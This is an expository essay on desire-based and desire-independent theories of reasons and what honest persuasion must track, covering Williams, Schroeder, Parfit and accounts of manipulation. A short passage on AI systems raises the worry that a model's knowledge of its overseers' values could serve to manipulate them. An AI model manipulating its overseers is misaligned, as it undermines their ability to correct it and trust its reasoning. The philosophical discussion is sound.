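# Desire-based and desire-independent theories of reasons, and what honest persuasion has to track

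## Reasons for action, persuasion and manipulation

A reason for action, in the sense that interests most philosophers, is something that counts in favour of doing one thing rather than another. Some philosophers hold that such reasons always depend on the agent's desires, while others hold that at least some do not. This dispute in moral theory also bears on the ethics of influence, because many writers there separate honest persuasion from manipulation by asking whether the speaker offers good reasons. If what a listener has reason to do depends on what the listener wants, then a speaker who sets out to offer good reasons would seem to need some knowledge of those wants.

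### Reasons, desires and motives

*Reasons for Action* (2008), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on internal and external reasons, opens with Max and Caroline deciding whether to have dinner at a restaurant called the Alcove. Caroline mentions in its favour that it serves onion rings the size of doughnuts. Max mentions against it that parking there is hard at that time of day. Both are giving normative reasons, which are considerations that count for or against an action, whether or not they move the person.

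A motivating reason is the consideration for which a person acts. Suppose Max gives in and they go. He may go for the onion rings, or he may go because Caroline will then let him pick the film. In the second case, the onion rings counted in favour of going but were not why he went. A person can also act on a consideration that doesn't count in favour of the action. If the Alcove dropped onion rings from its menu last week and nobody told Max, he can still go for the onion rings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), a companion entry on justification and motivation, uses Othello as an example. Othello kills Desdemona for an infidelity that never took place, so what moves him is not a normative reason. His false belief came from Iago, who is also a favourite example of a manipulator.

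Normative reasons are usually described, metaphorically, as having weights. Bad parking may be a real reason for Max to stay away but be outweighed by the onion rings, in which case he ought to go, other things being equal. A speaker who hopes to offer good reasons can be wrong about whether a consideration counts as a reason or about how much weight it has.

Hardly anyone would deny that if Caroline loves onion rings, the onion rings at the Alcove give her a reason to go there. Philosophers dispute whether every reason depends on a person's desires or motivation in this way. Internalism about reasons is the view that a person has a reason only if it is suitably connected to what does or could motivate that person. Some internalists require a desire the person actually has, while others require only that the person would be motivated under favourable conditions, such as full information or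 faultless deliberation. The Humean theory of reasons, the best-known kind of internalism, is the view that every normative reason a person has is explained by some desire of that person. On this view, the onion rings give Caroline a reason to go to the Alcove because going would serve a desire of hers, and without any such desire she would have no such reason. Externalism about reasons, the denial of internalism, is the view that some normative reasons hold whatever the person desires or could come to desire. An externalist can maintain that a nasty husband has a reason to be nice to his wife even if no amount of sound deliberation from his existing motives would lead him to be nice to her.

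The example of the husband comes from Bernard Williams, whose paper *Internal and external reasons* begins with the point that sentences of the form "A has a reason to" do something seem open to two interpretations. Williams concluded from a supposed link between reasons and the explanation of action that the husband has no reason to be nice. Brunero explains in *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons* that this verdict matters well beyond the example, because morality, on a fairly ordinary understanding, seems to need reasons that apply to people regardless of their desires.

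Internalism and the Humean theory are different claims, although writers often use the label "internalism" for the Humean theory. Internalism requires a link between reasons and motivation, but leaves open what the link is and whether the reason explains the motivation or the reverse. The Humean theory requires a desire and makes that desire the source of the reason. Christine Korsgaard accepts a form of internalism but not the Humean theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on internal and external reasons, she holds that a reason is something that would motivate a practically rational person, and that being rational is a matter of consistent motivation by general principles, whatever desires the person starts with. Mark Schroeder traces reasons to desires, but accepts no substantial claim that a person's reasons must be able to motivate that person under some specified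 condition. If "internalism" is reserved for claims of that sort, he is a Humean but not an internalist. On the wider usage, which lets an actual desire supply the link with motivation, every Humean is an internalist, but many internalists are not Humeans. *Reasons for action* (Wiland, 2015) draws a similar line between "subjectivists", who hold that people have reason to do only what they want, and "internal reasons theorists", who hold that people have reason to do something only if the thought of doing it can motivate them.

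If Korsgaard is right, a speaker might in principle work out what a listener has reason to do by asking what would move any rational agent, without considering what this particular listener wants. Internalism alone therefore does not settle whether a persuader needs to know the other person's desires.

### Between rational persuasion and coercion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) begins with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to do one thing, but she plans to do another. He has tried and failed to persuade her with reasons, and he is unwilling to use force. He could still exaggerate the advantages of his option and play down its drawbacks, or make Tonya feel guilty about her preference. He could undermine her confidence in her own judgement until she relies on his. He could nag, or let her see that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship if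 she doesn't do what he wants. Several of these tactics have common names, such as "guilt trip", "gaslighting" and "emotional blackmail", and most people would count most of the tactics as manipulation.

Manipulation, then, lies somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion gives people reasons and leaves them to respond. Coercion, in Michael Kligman and Charles Culver's formulation, which the entry quotes, uses incentives so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist them. (An incentive is a benefit or penalty that someone attaches to a choice to influence it.) Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King illustrate this middle ground with a patient who takes a drug because the physician has made it clear that a refusal would be upsetting. The patient remains unconvinced that the drug is the best course, but gives way to keep on good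 terms with the doctor. Refusing would be awkward, though not overwhelmingly difficult as it would be under coercion.

Not all influence that falls between rational persuasion and coercion is manipulation. A candidate who wears a suit to a job interview hopes to make an impression, and the suit is poor evidence of what the candidate is like on other days, yet it would be odd to call wearing it manipulative. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body may give a smoker no new information and still seem a fair way to discourage smoking. A workable first description of manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually find objectionable. The word "usually" is needed because most philosophers who write on the subject accept that manipulation can sometimes be justified, for instance when an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing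 where a bomb is.

Sticking to true and relevant facts does not guarantee rational persuasion either. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear that 90 per cent of patients survive it than when they hear that 10 per cent die. The two statements give the same information, so if the figure is a reason to have the operation, it is equally a reason under either description. A surgeon who picks the wording for its effect has offered a good reason but has also used something other than that reason to get the patient to agree. Philosophers disagree about whether this is manipulation. The surgeon has to give one of the figures first, but that alone is a weak defence. Some bumping is inevitable on a crowded train, and this hardly excuses a passenger who uses the crush to bump a rival for a job out of the carriage as the doors close.

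The entry's March 2026 revision sorts most definitions of manipulation into three rough families. On bypassing accounts, manipulation is influence that gets around a person's deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, or that at least escapes the person's notice. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, for example, define it as hidden influence. These accounts fit misdirection well but nagging poorly, because people usually notice when they are being nagged. On trickery accounts, the manipulator gets another person to adopt something faulty, such as a false belief, excessive guilt, or a bad reason that passes for a good one. Iago and gaslighters fit this description, but peer pressure and emotional blackmail need not involve any such mistake. Pressure accounts start from those cases and treat manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion, although most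 of their proponents claim only that some manipulation works this way. Because each family seems to miss some clear cases, other philosophers combine them, and a few, including Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen, deny that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions will capture the concept.

### Which reasons count as good ones

The idea that a manipulator fails to offer good reasons appears in more than one of these families. Some trickery accounts use it directly. It also appears in the work of philosophers who think that manipulation is hostile to reason but does not strictly bypass it. Moti Gorin and Massimo Renzo, for instance, allow that a manipulated person's powers of reasoning may still be at work, and Renzo thinks the manipulator exploits them. The problem is that the influence fails to track the person's reasons or hinders their efforts to respond to them.

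The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation argues that this last group of accounts is hard to evaluate until their defenders settle which reasons they mean. The many notions of a reason include objective, subjective, procedural, substantive, moral and prudential ones.

The onion rings example illustrates the difficulty. Objective reasons are the facts that count for or against an action, the ones an informed adviser would take into account. Subjective reasons are things a person believes that might make it reasonable to act. Suppose Caroline, like Max, hasn't heard that the menu has changed. When she tells him about the onion rings, she gives him no objective reason to go to the Alcove, but if he trusts her, she does give him a good subjective one. A test based only on objective reasons, which ignored what Caroline believed, would treat her honest mistake like a lie. If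 the test considered only Max's subjective reasons, it would instead treat a lie like an honest mistake, because a liar who told him the same thing would leave him with the same beliefs and so the same subjective reason. Anyone who defends a reason-based standard (a test that counts influence as legitimate only if it offers, reveals or tracks good reasons) has to address both cases.

The word "subjective" can mislead here, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on justification and motivation uses it for dependence on what a person believes, while Wiland's "subjectivists" are concerned with dependence on what a person wants. Caroline could have every fact about the menu right and still be talking to a man who has no interest in fried onions. Has she then offered him a reason that he fails to appreciate, or no reason at all? The encyclopedia's list doesn't name dependence on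 desires, but this may be the kind of dependence that matters most for a persuader.

### The question

If honest persuasion consists in offering good reasons, does the persuader have to know what the other person values? Does the answer depend on which theory of reasons is true? The persuader might need a model of the person's values, that is, enough information about what the person cares about, and how much, to predict what they would treat as a reason.

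A quick argument suggests that what honest persuasion has to track depends on which theory of reasons is true. If the Humean theory is true, Caroline offers Max a reason to go to the Alcove only if going would serve one of his desires, so she must know something about his desires to offer him reasons on purpose, and not by luck. If externalism is true, some reasons hold for Max whatever he desires, and Caroline can offer him those without knowing what he wants.

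Both halves of the argument may be too hasty. An externalist can accept that many reasons depend on desires, since externalism requires only that some do not. An externalist and a Humean could therefore agree in every detail about where to have dinner. A Humean, meanwhile, might doubt that Caroline needs to know Max's tastes, since she can describe the menu and let him judge it by his own tastes.

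Claudia Mills remarks that a manipulator is interested in reasons only as "causal levers", so a bad reason may work as well as a good one, or better. To find these levers, a manipulator will want to know what the other person wants and fears, and how strongly. If honest persuasion required a model of the listener's values, persuaders would have to collect the same information that makes manipulation easy.

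The same tension arises for AI systems. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) forbids the AI model Claude to manipulate its overseers (the people with authority to instruct, correct or shut it down) and lets it influence them only by legitimate means, such as evidence and well-reasoned argument. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) calls for models that understand human intentions and values. Developers of a system subject to both demands would have to decide whether its knowledge of what its overseers value is necessary for honest persuasion or a threat to it.

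## Theories that make reasons depend on desires

Theories that tie reasons to desires disagree about which mental states count as desires, and about how an action must be connected to such a state for the person to have a reason to perform it. The answers determine which facts about someone we need to know to work out what they have reason to do. Bernard Williams's theory is the usual starting point, although he did not limit it to desires in the ordinary sense.

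### Williams's motivational set

*Internal and external reasons* starts from a simple model in which a person has a reason to do something if and only if doing it would serve one of their desires. Williams called the model "sub-Humean" because he thought Hume's own views were more complex. He then revised its account of desire and of how desires give rise to reasons.

Williams replaced the stock of desires with the agent's "subjective motivational set", or S. It contains desires, but also dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways, patterns of emotional reaction, personal loyalties, and projects that express a person's commitments. None of these has to be selfish. A woman who would never say she wants to visit a tedious uncle may still have a reason to visit him, because she is loyal to her family.

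The other revision deals with mistakes. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the stuff in front of him is gin, but it is petrol. Williams concluded that the man only thinks he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. He thought it would be very odd to say that the man has such a reason, though he felt some pull the other way. If the man drinks the petrol, we can explain this as we explain anything that people do for reasons, by citing what he wanted and how he thought he would get it. On the revised view, an element of S gives no reason if it depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong to think that the action would serve it. The case meets the first condition if we say that the man wants to drink the stuff in front of him, and the second if we say that he wants to drink gin.

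People can therefore be wrong about their own reasons. They can also have reasons they don't know about, because they are ignorant of some element in their own S or of some fact. Williams limited both possibilities. An unknown fact gives a reason only if it bears fairly closely and immediately on what the person does. Otherwise it is better to say that the person would have a reason if they knew the fact. An unconscious desire gives a reason only if the action could answer a question the person might deliberate about with that desire in view. Unconscious desires that connect with behaviour only symbolically may explain what people do without giving them a reason to do it.

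A sound deliberative route links S to an action. It is a course of reasoning, free of factual error, that starts from what is already in S and ends with some motivation to perform the action. Besides finding means to ends, people work out how to fit two aims into one day, decide which of two conflicting aims matters more to them, or settle what would make for an entertaining evening, given that they want one. They also use their imagination. Someone who gets a more concrete sense of what an outcome would be like may stop wanting it or come to want something new, and Williams noted that persuasion by other people can encourage this. The wants a persuader appeals to are therefore not fixed. Williams also accepted that there is no sharp line between rational thought and "inspiration and conversion". This makes it somewhat vague what reasons a person has, and he counted that vagueness as a merit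 of the theory.

Because this account is so generous, it is hard to be sure that anyone lacks a reason. A patient who needs a medicine may persistently and convincingly deny any interest in preserving his health. Williams suggested that people who still say he has a reason to take it may be assuming that, at some level, he must want to be well. If they are wrong, and no sound deliberation would motivate him to take the medicine, then he has no reason to take it in the internal sense. Williams stressed that these conditions are very strong and that people seldom know that they hold.

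The same caution applies to the husband who has no motive to treat his wife well. He lacks a reason to do so only if sound reasoning from what he cares about, such as peace at home or his children's good opinion, would not lead him to it. Even then, other people can call him cruel or selfish and say that things would be a lot nicer if he changed. Their only mistake would be to insist that he still has a reason to change. Williams thinks this amounts to accusing him of irrationality, and he calls the accusation "bluff".

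### The argument from explanation

Williams used the example of Owen Wingrave to argue that a reason must connect with S. Owen, a character in a Henry James story, hates everything about military life, but his family urges him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. They would still claim that there is a reason for him to enlist if they learned that nothing in his S would lead him to do it, so they must mean the claim in an external sense. Williams argued that if something can be a reason for action, then someone could act for that reason, and it would help to explain what they did. An external reason could not by itself explain anything Owen does, since it is supposed to hold even while he has no motive to enlist. His coming to believe in the reason might explain his action. His family's moving rhetoric might give him both the belief and the motive, but a defender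 of external reasons needs him to gain the motive because he has come to believe the claim by thinking the matter through correctly. Williams could see nothing in Owen from which such thinking could start.

Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, sets out the argument that most readers have found in this passage, which goes roughly as follows:

1. A consideration is a reason for a person to do something only if believing it can motivate the person to do it.
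2. Believing it can motivate the person only if something in the person's motivational set could bring this about.
3. If the consideration is an external reason, nothing in the person's motivational set could bring this about.
4. Therefore there are no external reasons.

Finlay complains that this is obscure in two places. "Can motivate" might mean that the belief would motivate the person if they were ideally rational, or only that it would if they deliberated soundly. The motivational set might contain only desires and similar states, or it might contain any disposition to be moved. Combining these readings gives four arguments, which all look weak for reasons Finlay collects from earlier critics.

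| | The set contains only desire-like states | The set contains any disposition to be moved |
|---|---|---|
| **The belief would motivate an ideally rational person** | Assumes that rationality cannot itself require a motive the person lacks, which externalists dispute | Leaves room for Kantian reasons, and assumes that becoming rational could not give someone a wholly new disposition |
| **The belief would motivate after sound deliberation** | Assumes that beliefs cannot motivate by themselves, and overlooks new desires that deliberation might create | Makes the second premise trivial, so that the first premise amounts to the conclusion |

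Williams remarked in *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame* (1989) that something about his view, or about his ways of expressing it, "easily leads to misunderstanding". Finlay thinks that nearly everyone has misunderstood it, and reads Williams as making a claim about what the word "reason" means. On this reading, to believe that a consideration is a reason for someone is to believe that it explains why they would be inclined to act if they deliberated soundly. An external reason would then have to explain a person's inclination independently of everything that motivates them, and nobody could have evidence for such an explanation.

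This reading avoids the objections in the table. It also changes Williams's target to the view that people can correctly recognise their reasons without any psychological information about themselves. Finlay finds this view in Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism*. If Williams is right to reject it, a persuader who wants to deliberately offer someone a reason would seem to need some psychological information about that person too.

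Finlay suggests that the argument's weakest point is its claim about meaning, and he does not claim that the argument succeeds. Even if a reason is some kind of explanation, it may explain why acting would be good in some respect rather than why the person would act. An externalist who holds this view can accept everything Williams said about motivation and still think that Owen's family might have been right about some other reason. Internalists who want a firmer foundation have looked elsewhere. Kate Manne, for example, starts from what it is to reason with another person.

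### Ronnie and Bradley

Mark Schroeder's case for the Humean theory does not depend on any claim that reasons must be able to motivate. Schroeder, in *The Humean Theory of Reasons*, describes two people who could both go to a party where there will be dancing. Ronnie likes to dance, while Bradley can't stand even being around it. The fact that there will be dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go, but it is a reason for Bradley to stay away. Something about their psychologies seems to explain the difference, and the Humean theory generalises from this: every reason has the same kind of explanation as Ronnie's. (Externalists accept the example but deny that it generalises, or explain it without giving desire the main role.)

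Schroeder generalises from Ronnie rather than from a moral case because it is better to begin with reasons that some people have and others lack. Suppose that Katie needs help, and that this is a reason for anyone to help her. If everyone has this reason, there is nobody without it to compare them with, so the case tells us little about what makes something a reason for a particular person. Similarly, if everyone were descended from Eve, an investigator who wanted to know what makes one person another's ancestor would learn little from her, and more from someone with many descendants and many non-descendants.

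Promises can also create such differences. Al has promised to meet Rose for lunch at a diner, and Andy has promised to visit his mother in hospital, so at noon they have reasons to go to different places. Schroeder traces this difference to a reason they share to keep their promises, since breaking a promise is a breach of trust. He doubts that anything similar lies behind reasons like Ronnie's. Brett wants to finish his doctorate and also wants to be a rock star, so he has a reason to work on his dissertation and a reason to record an album. Schroeder has never heard a good account of what single fact could count in favour of both, and also of Ronnie's going to the party and of whatever else anyone wants to do. He suggests instead that having a suitable desire is part of what it is to have a reason, much as having three sides is part of what it is to be a triangle.

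Schroeder claims only that this argument gives a presumption in favour of the Humean theory. It gives philosophers a place to look if they hope to explain all reasons in one way, so it offers no guidance to someone who thinks that reasons come in two basic kinds. Still, it lets philosophers defend the theory without settling the disputes about motivation that made Williams's argument so hard to assess.

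According to Schroeder's full definition, quoted in McPherson's *Mark Schroeder's Hypotheticalism*, a fact R is a reason for a person X to do A when X desires some outcome p and R is part of what explains why X's doing A promotes p. An action promotes an outcome, roughly, when it makes the outcome more likely than it would be if the person did nothing. In Ronnie's case, R is the fact that there will be dancing, A is going to the party, and p is that he dances.

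On this definition the desire is a background condition and not part of the reason. Schroeder (2007), in *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons*, compares it to the conditions that must hold for something to be a carrot, which are not part of the carrot. Someone can therefore give Ronnie a complete reason by telling him that there will be dancing, without mentioning his tastes. More than one desire can also make the same fact a reason. Susan wants coffee, and she also wants to discuss a new idea with other philosophers, who tend to gather where there is coffee. Either desire is enough to make the coffee in the lounge a reason for her to go there. A colleague who knew about only one of these desires could still name a genuine reason, and so could a colleague who guessed the one she had lost, as long as she still had the other.

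### Which desires count

Schroeder observes that Ronnie's reason might depend on what he desires, values, cares about, enjoys or wants to want. These usually go together, so it is difficult to tell from examples which one explains his reason. When they differ, what a persuader has to find out depends on which one explains the reason.

In the simplest version, a person's reasons depend entirely on what they want now and what would actually promote it. These desires are comparatively easy to learn about, though behaviour alone does not reveal them. People act on beliefs as well as desires, so a man who pours petrol into his glass by mistake looks as if he wants to drink petrol. Asking him what he is drinking would reveal the mistake. But asking does not always work, because people may be unaware of some of their desires or embarrassed to admit to them.

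The simple version also seems to generate too many reasons. Schroeder imagines an Aunt Margaret who wants to recreate on Mars a scene from a Martha Stewart catalogue. The theory seems to imply that she has a reason to build a spacecraft in her backyard. If a reason's weight were proportional to the strength of the desire behind it and to how well the action promotes that desire, it might even be true that Margaret ought to build one, provided she wanted the scene badly enough.

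Schroeder accepts that Margaret has a reason but denies that it has much weight. He argues that calling something a reason usually implies that it is worth considering, which is why bad reasons sound like no reasons at all. "You have a reason to eat your car" sounds false. It sounds slightly less absurd when the speaker adds that the car contains the recommended daily allowance of iron, and slightly less again when the speaker admits that this is about as poor as reasons get. Schroeder holds that a reason's weight depends on how much weight it is correct to give it when deliberating, and he explains correctness by reasons that everyone who deliberates would share. If he is right, someone who knew exactly how much Margaret wanted her Martian scene would still not know how much that desire should count.

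A different response is to count only idealised desires, the ones a person would have after correcting false beliefs and deliberating soundly. Williams's theory does this, since it discounts desires that depend on error but still starts from the person's actual S. Schroeder (2010), in *reply to shafer-landau, mcpherson, and dancy*, says he could easily restrict his own theory to informed desires, and that he included uninformed ones partly to show how much his response could handle without that restriction.

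On the idealised version, a person's reasons depend partly on what they would want in a situation that may never arise. Their present behaviour is indirect evidence of this, because it shows what they want given any false beliefs they now have. Their testimony is also indirect evidence, because even a sincere person may not know what they would want after learning something new. An outsider can sometimes judge better. For example, a bystander who knows that the bottle contains petrol can tell that the man has no reason to drink from it. But where sound deliberation could lead the same person to different conclusions, there may be no definite answer.

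Idealisation also raises a question that Michael Smith made familiar, which is whether a person has reason to do what an improved version of them would do, or what that version would want the actual person to do. In Smith's example, a squash player has just lost humiliatingly and is so angry that he might hit his opponent if he went over to shake hands. A calmer, fully rational version of him would shake hands, but would want the actual player to leave the court. Smith takes the second option, so on his view a person's reasons depend partly on their actual weaknesses, and an adviser would need to know about the player's temper as well as his considered aims.

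A third version counts only endorsed desires, those that the person values having or wants to have. Caroline might love onion rings and wish that she didn't. A theory of present desires would still give her a reason to go to the Alcove, while a theory of endorsed desires would not, unless going would serve some other desire she endorsed. On this version, her reasons depend on her attitude to her own desires, and her behaviour can be a badly misleading guide to that attitude, since she might order onion rings every week and regret it each time. What she says about herself is probably better evidence, although people are often tempted to claim more admirable desires than the ones they endorse in practice. A persuader who studied her orders and one who listened to her talk about her diet could form quite different views of her values.

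Whichever desires count, learning about one's own reasons may differ from learning about someone else's. On Schroeder's account, as McPherson explains it, part of having a desire is that certain considerations strike the person as reasons. When Ronnie hears about the dancing, it seems to him to count in favour of going, but nothing in his desires makes Bradley's reasons strike him that way. This fits cases like judging that a friend has a reason to order the bok choy, where one has to rely on beliefs about the friend's taste in vegetables. But it fits badly when Katie needs help, because, McPherson argues, it seems just as immediately obvious that you have a reason to help her as that I do.

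Schroeder concedes that the difference has long bothered him. If his account is right, he says, judgements about other people's reasons must come either from some kind of imaginative simulation or from general judgements about what people have reason to do. A persuader who relies on simulation may overlook the other person's desires. If Ronnie imagines being invited to the party but forgets to imagine hating dancing, as Bradley does, he will conclude that Bradley ought to go.

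### Reasons that everyone shares

A theory can make reasons depend on desires, or on motivation more broadly, and still hold that everyone shares some reasons. Finlay points out that Williams professed no basic disagreement with Christine Korsgaard on this point. If everyone has a capacity for practical reason that, properly used, would lead them to be moved by some consideration, then that consideration is an internal reason for everyone. Williams and Korsgaard disagree about how much this capacity can achieve without relying on the particular things a person already cares about.

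Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), analysed a person's reasons in terms of what that person would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. He claimed that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. Those circumstances can include a person's tastes, so Ronnie, who likes dancing, and Bradley, who hates it, may still have different reasons. But if both were fully rational, they would agree that someone who likes dancing has a reason to go to the party and that someone who hates it has a reason to stay away. Smith thought that the idea of a normative reason assumes this convergence, so if it failed to occur, there would be no normative reasons at all, not even different ones for each person.

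On Smith's view, a person's reasons depend only on their circumstances and on what fully rational people would want done in those circumstances. The circumstances may be easy to learn, but it is hard to know whether fully rational people would all want the same thing, because nobody has observed such a person, and actual agreement might come from a shared upbringing or a shared mistake. It is also unclear why people who start with very different desires should end up with the same ones. Williams doubted that reasoning alone could bring a thoroughly selfish person to care about others, and remarked that the trouble with such people is not typically irrationality.

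In *Moral Reason* (2014), Julia Markovits tries to establish shared moral reasons with a less demanding account of rationality. She keeps the internalist idea that people's reasons depend on the ends they already have. On her account, rationality is procedural, so it requires things like keeping one's attitudes consistent but doesn't require any particular ends. She argues, on Kantian grounds, that anyone who treats their own ends as worth pursuing is committed to treating themselves as valuable, and cannot consistently deny the same value to other people. If the argument works, the husband has a reason to treat his wife well as long as he values anything at all, because consistency then requires him to value her too.

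The relevant facts about the husband would then be very easy to learn. Almost any purposeful behaviour shows that a person values something, and a speaker could know that the husband has this reason without knowing which ends he has. The philosophical argument is harder to defend. The husband might reply that his ends matter to him and that he doesn't claim they matter in any further sense. It is then not obvious that he contradicts himself by being indifferent to his wife's ends.

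Schroeder's first proposal for shared reasons does not require even that much agreement. If the coffee in the lounge can be a reason for Susan because of either of two desires, then perhaps Katie's need for help is a reason for everyone because of almost any desire they might have. This requires that a very weak link between an action and a desire be enough to give someone a reason. Schroeder supports the weak link with the example of a driver who wants to be home by six and can choose between three routes. One is ugly but will get her home on time. One is scenic but will certainly make her late. The third is equally scenic and gives her some chance of being on time. Even if that chance is only one per cent, her wish to be home by six still gives her some reason to prefer the third route to the second. Perhaps acting morally promotes practically any desire at least this much. Schroeder also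 denies that a reason's weight depends on the strength of the desire and the strength of the link, so he can say that a reason with such a slight basis in someone's desires might still be weighty.

McPherson objects that a link this weak would make everything a reason for everything. There is a tiny chance that scratching one's ear, or trying to drive off a cliff, will lead to getting home on time. And if Katie's need explains why helping her would promote some desire that any given person has, then by the same loose standard it would also explain why harming her would. The theory needs a link weak enough to give everyone a reason to help Katie but strong enough not to give everyone a reason to harm her, and McPherson doubts that such a link exists.

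Schroeder no longer thinks that moral behaviour must serve nearly every desire. He now thinks it would be enough if every moral agent had some desire that it serves. He also no longer insists that everyone who has any reasons has moral ones, since young children and some animals seem to act for reasons without being able to appreciate moral ones. He explores, without endorsing, the possibility that moral agents want to live up to what others can legitimately expect of them, perhaps because they want esteem or love, or simply don't want others to despise them. He admits that he does not know whether the whole project can succeed.

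The revised proposal makes shared reasons depend on a fact about people that is less trivial than having some desire, but much easier to learn than everything in their motivational sets. In the husband's case, a speaker would have to find out whether he cares what anyone thinks of him. If he does, his behaviour would probably show it, even if he denied it.

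## Theories that make reasons independent of desires

Externalists hold that a wife's unhappiness can be enough to give her husband a reason to treat her better. Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon, two of the best-known recent externalists, go further than externalism requires. They argue that even everyday reasons, such as reasons to eat ice cream or buy a computer, come from what is good about doing these things and hardly ever from wanting to do them.

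### Reasons for wanting things

Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, contrasts desire-based theories with "value-based" ones, on which reasons come from facts about what is good or worth achieving. If a drug is safe and effective, those facts give a patient reasons both to want it and to take it. The patient's desire adds no further reason, because it is only a response to those facts. Parfit is inclined to think that calling the drug good adds no further reason either. He follows what Scanlon calls the "buck-passing" view, on which calling something good just means that it has other features, such as safety, that give people reasons.

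Many people believe that all reasons come from desires. Parfit thinks they are mistaken, and that the mistake is common because people mostly want what is worth having, so desire-based and value-based theories usually give them reasons to do the same things. The theories differ on how strong those reasons are. On most desire-based theories, a stronger desire makes for a stronger reason, while on a value-based theory, a reason's strength depends on how worthwhile the aim is. This difference matters because people often prefer the less worthwhile of two aims.

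Scanlon reaches a similar view through an account of what desires are. As Chang explains in *Can Desires Provide Reasons for Action?*, Scanlon thinks that to desire something, in the ordinary sense, is to have one's attention drawn insistently to considerations that seem to count in its favour. Someone might keep dwelling on the features of a new computer while believing that the old one does everything they need. If that belief is right, the features only seem to be reasons, and dwelling on them doesn't make them real ones. If there is a reason to buy the computer, it is, for example, that the person would enjoy it or would write papers faster. Scanlon does allow that a desire can be evidence of a reason.

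Joseph Raz argues that wanting something, unless it is a mere urge, involves believing that it is good in some way. He concludes that counting the desire as a further reason would count the same value twice. Jonathan Dancy holds that a desire can pass on the reasons behind it but cannot add to those reasons. Tanyi (2006), in *An Essay on the Desire-Based Reasons Model*, defends this claim against apparent counterexamples, including urges and desires for pleasure.

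Chang thinks some desires do give reasons. Walking down the street, she sometimes feels like turning a cartwheel. The idea simply appeals to her, not because of a compulsion or a belief that she has a reason to do it. She argues that feeling like it can itself be a reason, so some reasons come from desires and others from value. This makes her an externalist too. Scanlon partly concedes the point, and Heathwood quotes him as leaving room for desires to give reasons in "special, rather trivial cases". Parfit makes no exceptions, and would presumably say that the reason to turn the cartwheel is that it would be fun.

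### Agony on a Tuesday

Parfit's best-known example against desire-based theories is a man with Future Tuesday Indifference. The man cares about his future suffering in the usual way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He has no false beliefs. He knows that pain on Tuesdays will hurt just as much and be just as much his own, and that Tuesday is only a division of the calendar. Yet he would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, because the greater pain is a strong reason against it and the date is no reason for it. On a theory that bases reasons only on what the man wants now, or would want now after informed deliberation, he may have no reason to choose differently. Parfit raises the same objection with a more familiar example, a smoker who doesn't care about her distant future and wouldn't come to care by thinking about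 it.

In *On What Matters*, Parfit turned this into what he called the Agony Argument. He argued that everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony, that theories that base reasons on present desires cannot guarantee this, and that those theories are therefore false. In *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, Sobel points out why agony is a better test than the cruel husband. Many Humeans are willing to say that a person might have no reason to be moral, but it is much harder to say that someone might have no reason to avoid agony.

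Sharon Street has defended the man, or at least one version of him. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post about her paper, she thinks the case is less clear than it looks. If the man's attitude changes at midnight, so that on Tuesday he is horrified by what he has arranged, then his earlier and later selves are in conflict, almost as if somebody else took over his body each week. If he stays indifferent throughout Tuesday, he may meet the pain as calmly as a monk on hot coals. In that case he hardly suffers, and his preference no longer seems so mad.

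The post replies with a choice. The man can have intense suffering on a Tuesday, from a machine that also convinces him it is Wednesday, so his usual calm does not help. Or he can have moderate suffering on a Wednesday. If he picks Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he picks Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit said. This shows that the example has to hold the badness of the experience fixed. A determined Humean could still say that the man who picks Tuesday is very strange but not making a mistake, and then there is little left to appeal to except intuition.

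Sobel prefers to agree with Parfit about the man's reasons but explain them in Humean terms. Parfit himself holds that a sensation is agony because the person intensely dislikes it, and that nobody has reasons to like or dislike sensations. The man will have this dislike on Tuesday, and a Humean can say that it will then give him a reason to want the pain to stop. The Humean still needs to link that reason to his choice today. Michael Smith had suggested that the man's desires draw an arbitrary line and so are less coherent than other people's. Parfit answered that a line is arbitrary only if nothing about the things on either side gives us a reason to draw it, and that desire-based theorists don't believe in such reasons. Sobel instead proposes the principle that if a person will later have a reason to get something, they have a reason now to help bring it about. This principle doesn't determine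 what anyone should care about in the first place. Parfit's definition of a desire-based theory excludes it because the definition counts only present desires, but Sobel advises the principle's supporters to keep it and give up the label if they must.

If Sobel is right, the example refutes only theories limited to present desires. Someone who wanted to warn the man would tell him that the Tuesday operation will be far more painful, and both Sobel and Parfit would count this as a good reason to avoid it, even if the man doesn't care.

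### Where chains of reasons end

Parfit also makes the more general objection that desire-based theories are "built on sand". Someone might want medical treatment to get well, want to get well to finish a great work of art, and want to finish it to win posthumous fame. Each of these reasons gets its force from the next. If fame is worth having for its own sake, the chain ends in a fact that supports all the rest. On a desire-based theory, it ends in a desire for fame that the person has no reason to have. Hume explained exercise by the desire for health, and the desire for health by the hatred of pain, and wrote that something must be "desirable on its own account". Parfit thinks that, on Hume's own theory, he should have written "desired" instead.

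Dancy gives a version of the same argument, and Shemmer (2013), in *Self-Governance, Reasons and Self-Determination*, sets it out in steps:

1. A desire cannot give a person a reason to keep that very desire.
2. A desire that gives no reason to keep it cannot give a reason to act on it.
3. Therefore no desire gives a reason to act on it.

Shemmer defends the second premise as follows. Suppose that a desire gives someone a reason to act and that nothing counts in favour of keeping the desire. The person could then rationally will the desire away, if that were possible, and the reason would disappear with it. But reasons aren't supposed to be things that people can rationally wish away.

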